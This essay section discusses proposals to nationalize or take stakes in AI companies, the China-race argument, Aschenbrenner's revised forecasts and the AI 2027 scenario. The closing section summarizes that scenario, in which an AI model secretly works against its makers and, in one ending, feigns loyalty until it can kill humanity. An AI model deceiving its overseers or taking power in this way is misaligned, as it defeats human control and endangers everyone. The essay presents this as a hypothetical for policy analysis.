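By early June, senior officials in the Republican administration had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a portion of their profits, according to press reports that Adam Thierer cites in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. He and the administration were discussing versions of the same idea, but neither was proposing that the government build AGI.

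Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". Cheng instead used "soft nationalization" to mean government control. A government can have either ownership or control without the other. It could take half of a company's profits but have no say over training. The National Security Agency tried to decide what Anthropic could study, though it owns no part of the company.

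Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security state from the left, wants the government to both own and control the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not be allowed to keep. Many readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, and one pointed to France, which paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarified that the owners should get nothing and that the government can use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

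His reasons are mostly about power at home. The companies expect to eliminate huge numbers of office jobs, they are embedding themselves in the security agencies, and some of their own researchers think AI could kill everyone within a decade. He is especially angry about a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because the ordinary law would still apply to deaths below the threshold for blocking a release. He is more convincing when he says that outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, because almost nobody outside the laboratories can check.

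The law is a serious obstacle to Ackerman's plan. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court overturned the order within two months because Congress had not authorized it. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, and the remaining powers, though broad, don't include confiscation.

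Thierer would object to government ownership even if the law allowed it. He thinks competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He adds that government control of information technology threatens free speech. He would rather address concerns about jobs or the distribution of wealth with broad taxes, and other harms with rules that apply to everyone.

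This is a strong argument against equity stakes. If the government owned half of Anthropic, it would lose money whenever its regulators delayed a model, so the only body that can order a delay would have a financial reason not to. The argument is weaker against Ackerman's main claim. Nobody wants companies to compete to design the best weapon of mass destruction, so Thierer has to deny that AI is such a weapon or explain how rules alone would contain it. Amodei's proposal to test dangerous models before release is one way to contain it through rules, without government ownership.

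### What the China race is used for

In 2024 nearly everyone who wanted a government project wanted it because of China. That is no longer true, and some of the current arguments don't depend on what China does. Ackerman presents nationalization as a question of sovereignty over American companies, and the official talks in June were about shares and profits.

People in Washington still invoke the AI race with China, but now mostly to argue against government control. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of American AI as dangerous. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) calls the story of an existential battle with China a convenient shield for the industry. Both outlets are hostile to the AI companies, but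 their account fits how those companies had already used China in their lobbying. It also fits the government's actions on chips, which make little sense as preparation for a war over AGI.

The belief that America must beat China could lead the government to take charge of AGI development or to leave it to companies. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge because startups can't keep secrets from a determined state. The Trump administration mostly left development to the companies, and their rapid progress gave it little reason to reconsider.

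Strategists who still think about the race have become less attached to a single project. In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarizes a RAND paper on how the United States should approach superintelligence. RAND recommends a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action", in which the government should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the transition will go. The money would pay for AI safety work, tools for verifying agreements, an overhaul of the security agencies, and emergency plans. The aim is to secure an American advantage and ensure "humanity's survival with agency".

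This is a more cautious response to uncertainty than the commission's, which was to start racing. An emergency plan could include a national project, and having the plan ready would address Mowshowitz's worry that officials will notice too late. But keeping every option open can become a reason never to choose one, and some options expire. For example, a treaty that stops both countries well short of superintelligence is possible only before they get there.

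### Aschenbrenner in late 2026

In a letter to his investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner forecasts superintelligence in 2028, two years earlier than in *Situational Awareness*, which leaves less time for his project. Dina reports this as a firm prediction, while Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, writes that he considers the date plausible and the timing highly uncertain. Aschenbrenner's fund also projects that Claude will do 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027.

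The essay's 2024 timetable had the government project under way before the intelligence explosion. On the new dates, Washington would have about a year to merge the laboratories, move their researchers and build a chain of command, and it hasn't begun. Either Washington will have to act extraordinarily fast, or private companies will control superintelligence when it arrives, which is the outcome the essay was written to warn against.

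Faisal's account of the 167-page letter covers automated research, revenue and robots, and mentions no government project. A letter to investors is mostly about what to buy, so the omission doesn't show that its writer has changed his mind. He thinks the leading laboratories will be earning at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and he kept his early stake in Anthropic. Both would be natural if he expects the companies to stay independent, but they are also compatible with the joint venture he described in 2024, in which the companies would be well-paid contractors.

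He still worries about who will be in charge. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) summarizes a *New Yorker* profile in which he said that swarms of AI agents would give enormous leverage to the few people who direct them. He said two employees at his fund do the work of about 60 software engineers. He expects 2027 to be the last year that feels "a little normal".

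Aschenbrenner also drew a new lesson from Edmund Burke. In 2024 he cited Burke's respect for old institutions as a reason to trust the government with superintelligence. In the profile he admired Burke for predicting, nine years before Napoleon took power, that a military strongman would end the French Revolution, and he feared that AI could lead to something similar. Napoleon was a general who took power with the help of the army and of politicians inside the government. If that is the danger, a project that puts the best AI under a single chain of command would give a strongman the means to take power. Aschenbrenner could answer that a private strongman would be worse, but that was easier to argue when he was writing mainly about chief executives.

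### The government in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is the best-known scenario about superintelligence. It shares most of Aschenbrenner's expectations about the technology but gives the government a smaller and later role. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal one of the best models built by OpenBrain, an invented company, in early 2027, and some officials want to nationalize the company. Industry leaders persuade the president that this would ruin what makes the company productive. The president settles for tighter security and puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

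The government takes a share of control only in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. A committee of company executives and officials then has to decide whether to continue. The scenario has two endings:

- **Race:** the committee keeps going because China is close behind. The AI pretends to be loyal until it no longer needs people, and then kills them.
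- **Slowdown:** the committee switches to safer models. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move the other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The AI stays under control, and a handful of people end up with immense power.

This scenario looks more like the record of 2025 and 2026 than "The Project" does, though a scenario is not evidence about what will happen. In it, officials add one measure at a time, the president listens to the industry, and nobody builds an institution in advance. The consolidation that Aschenbrenner wanted early happens late and in a hurry, under a committee that exists only because an employee leaked a memo.
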